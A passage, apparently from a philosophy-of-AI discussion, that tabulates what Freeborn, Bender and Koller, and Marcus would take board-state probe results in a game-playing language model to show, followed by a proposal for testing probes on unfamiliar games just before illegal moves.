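| Freeborn | Stable predictions that the system derives itself | Little, since the probe isn't part of the system |
| Bender and Koller | A link between symbols and what people mean by them | Nothing |
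| Marcus | Reliable use of the board in new situations | Nothing, if the test games are familiar |

A probe score could matter more if researchers measured it in unfamiliar games, just before the model makes an illegal move. A lower score there would strengthen the case that the model represents the board in Harding's sense, if the illegal moves were legal on the board the probe decoded.
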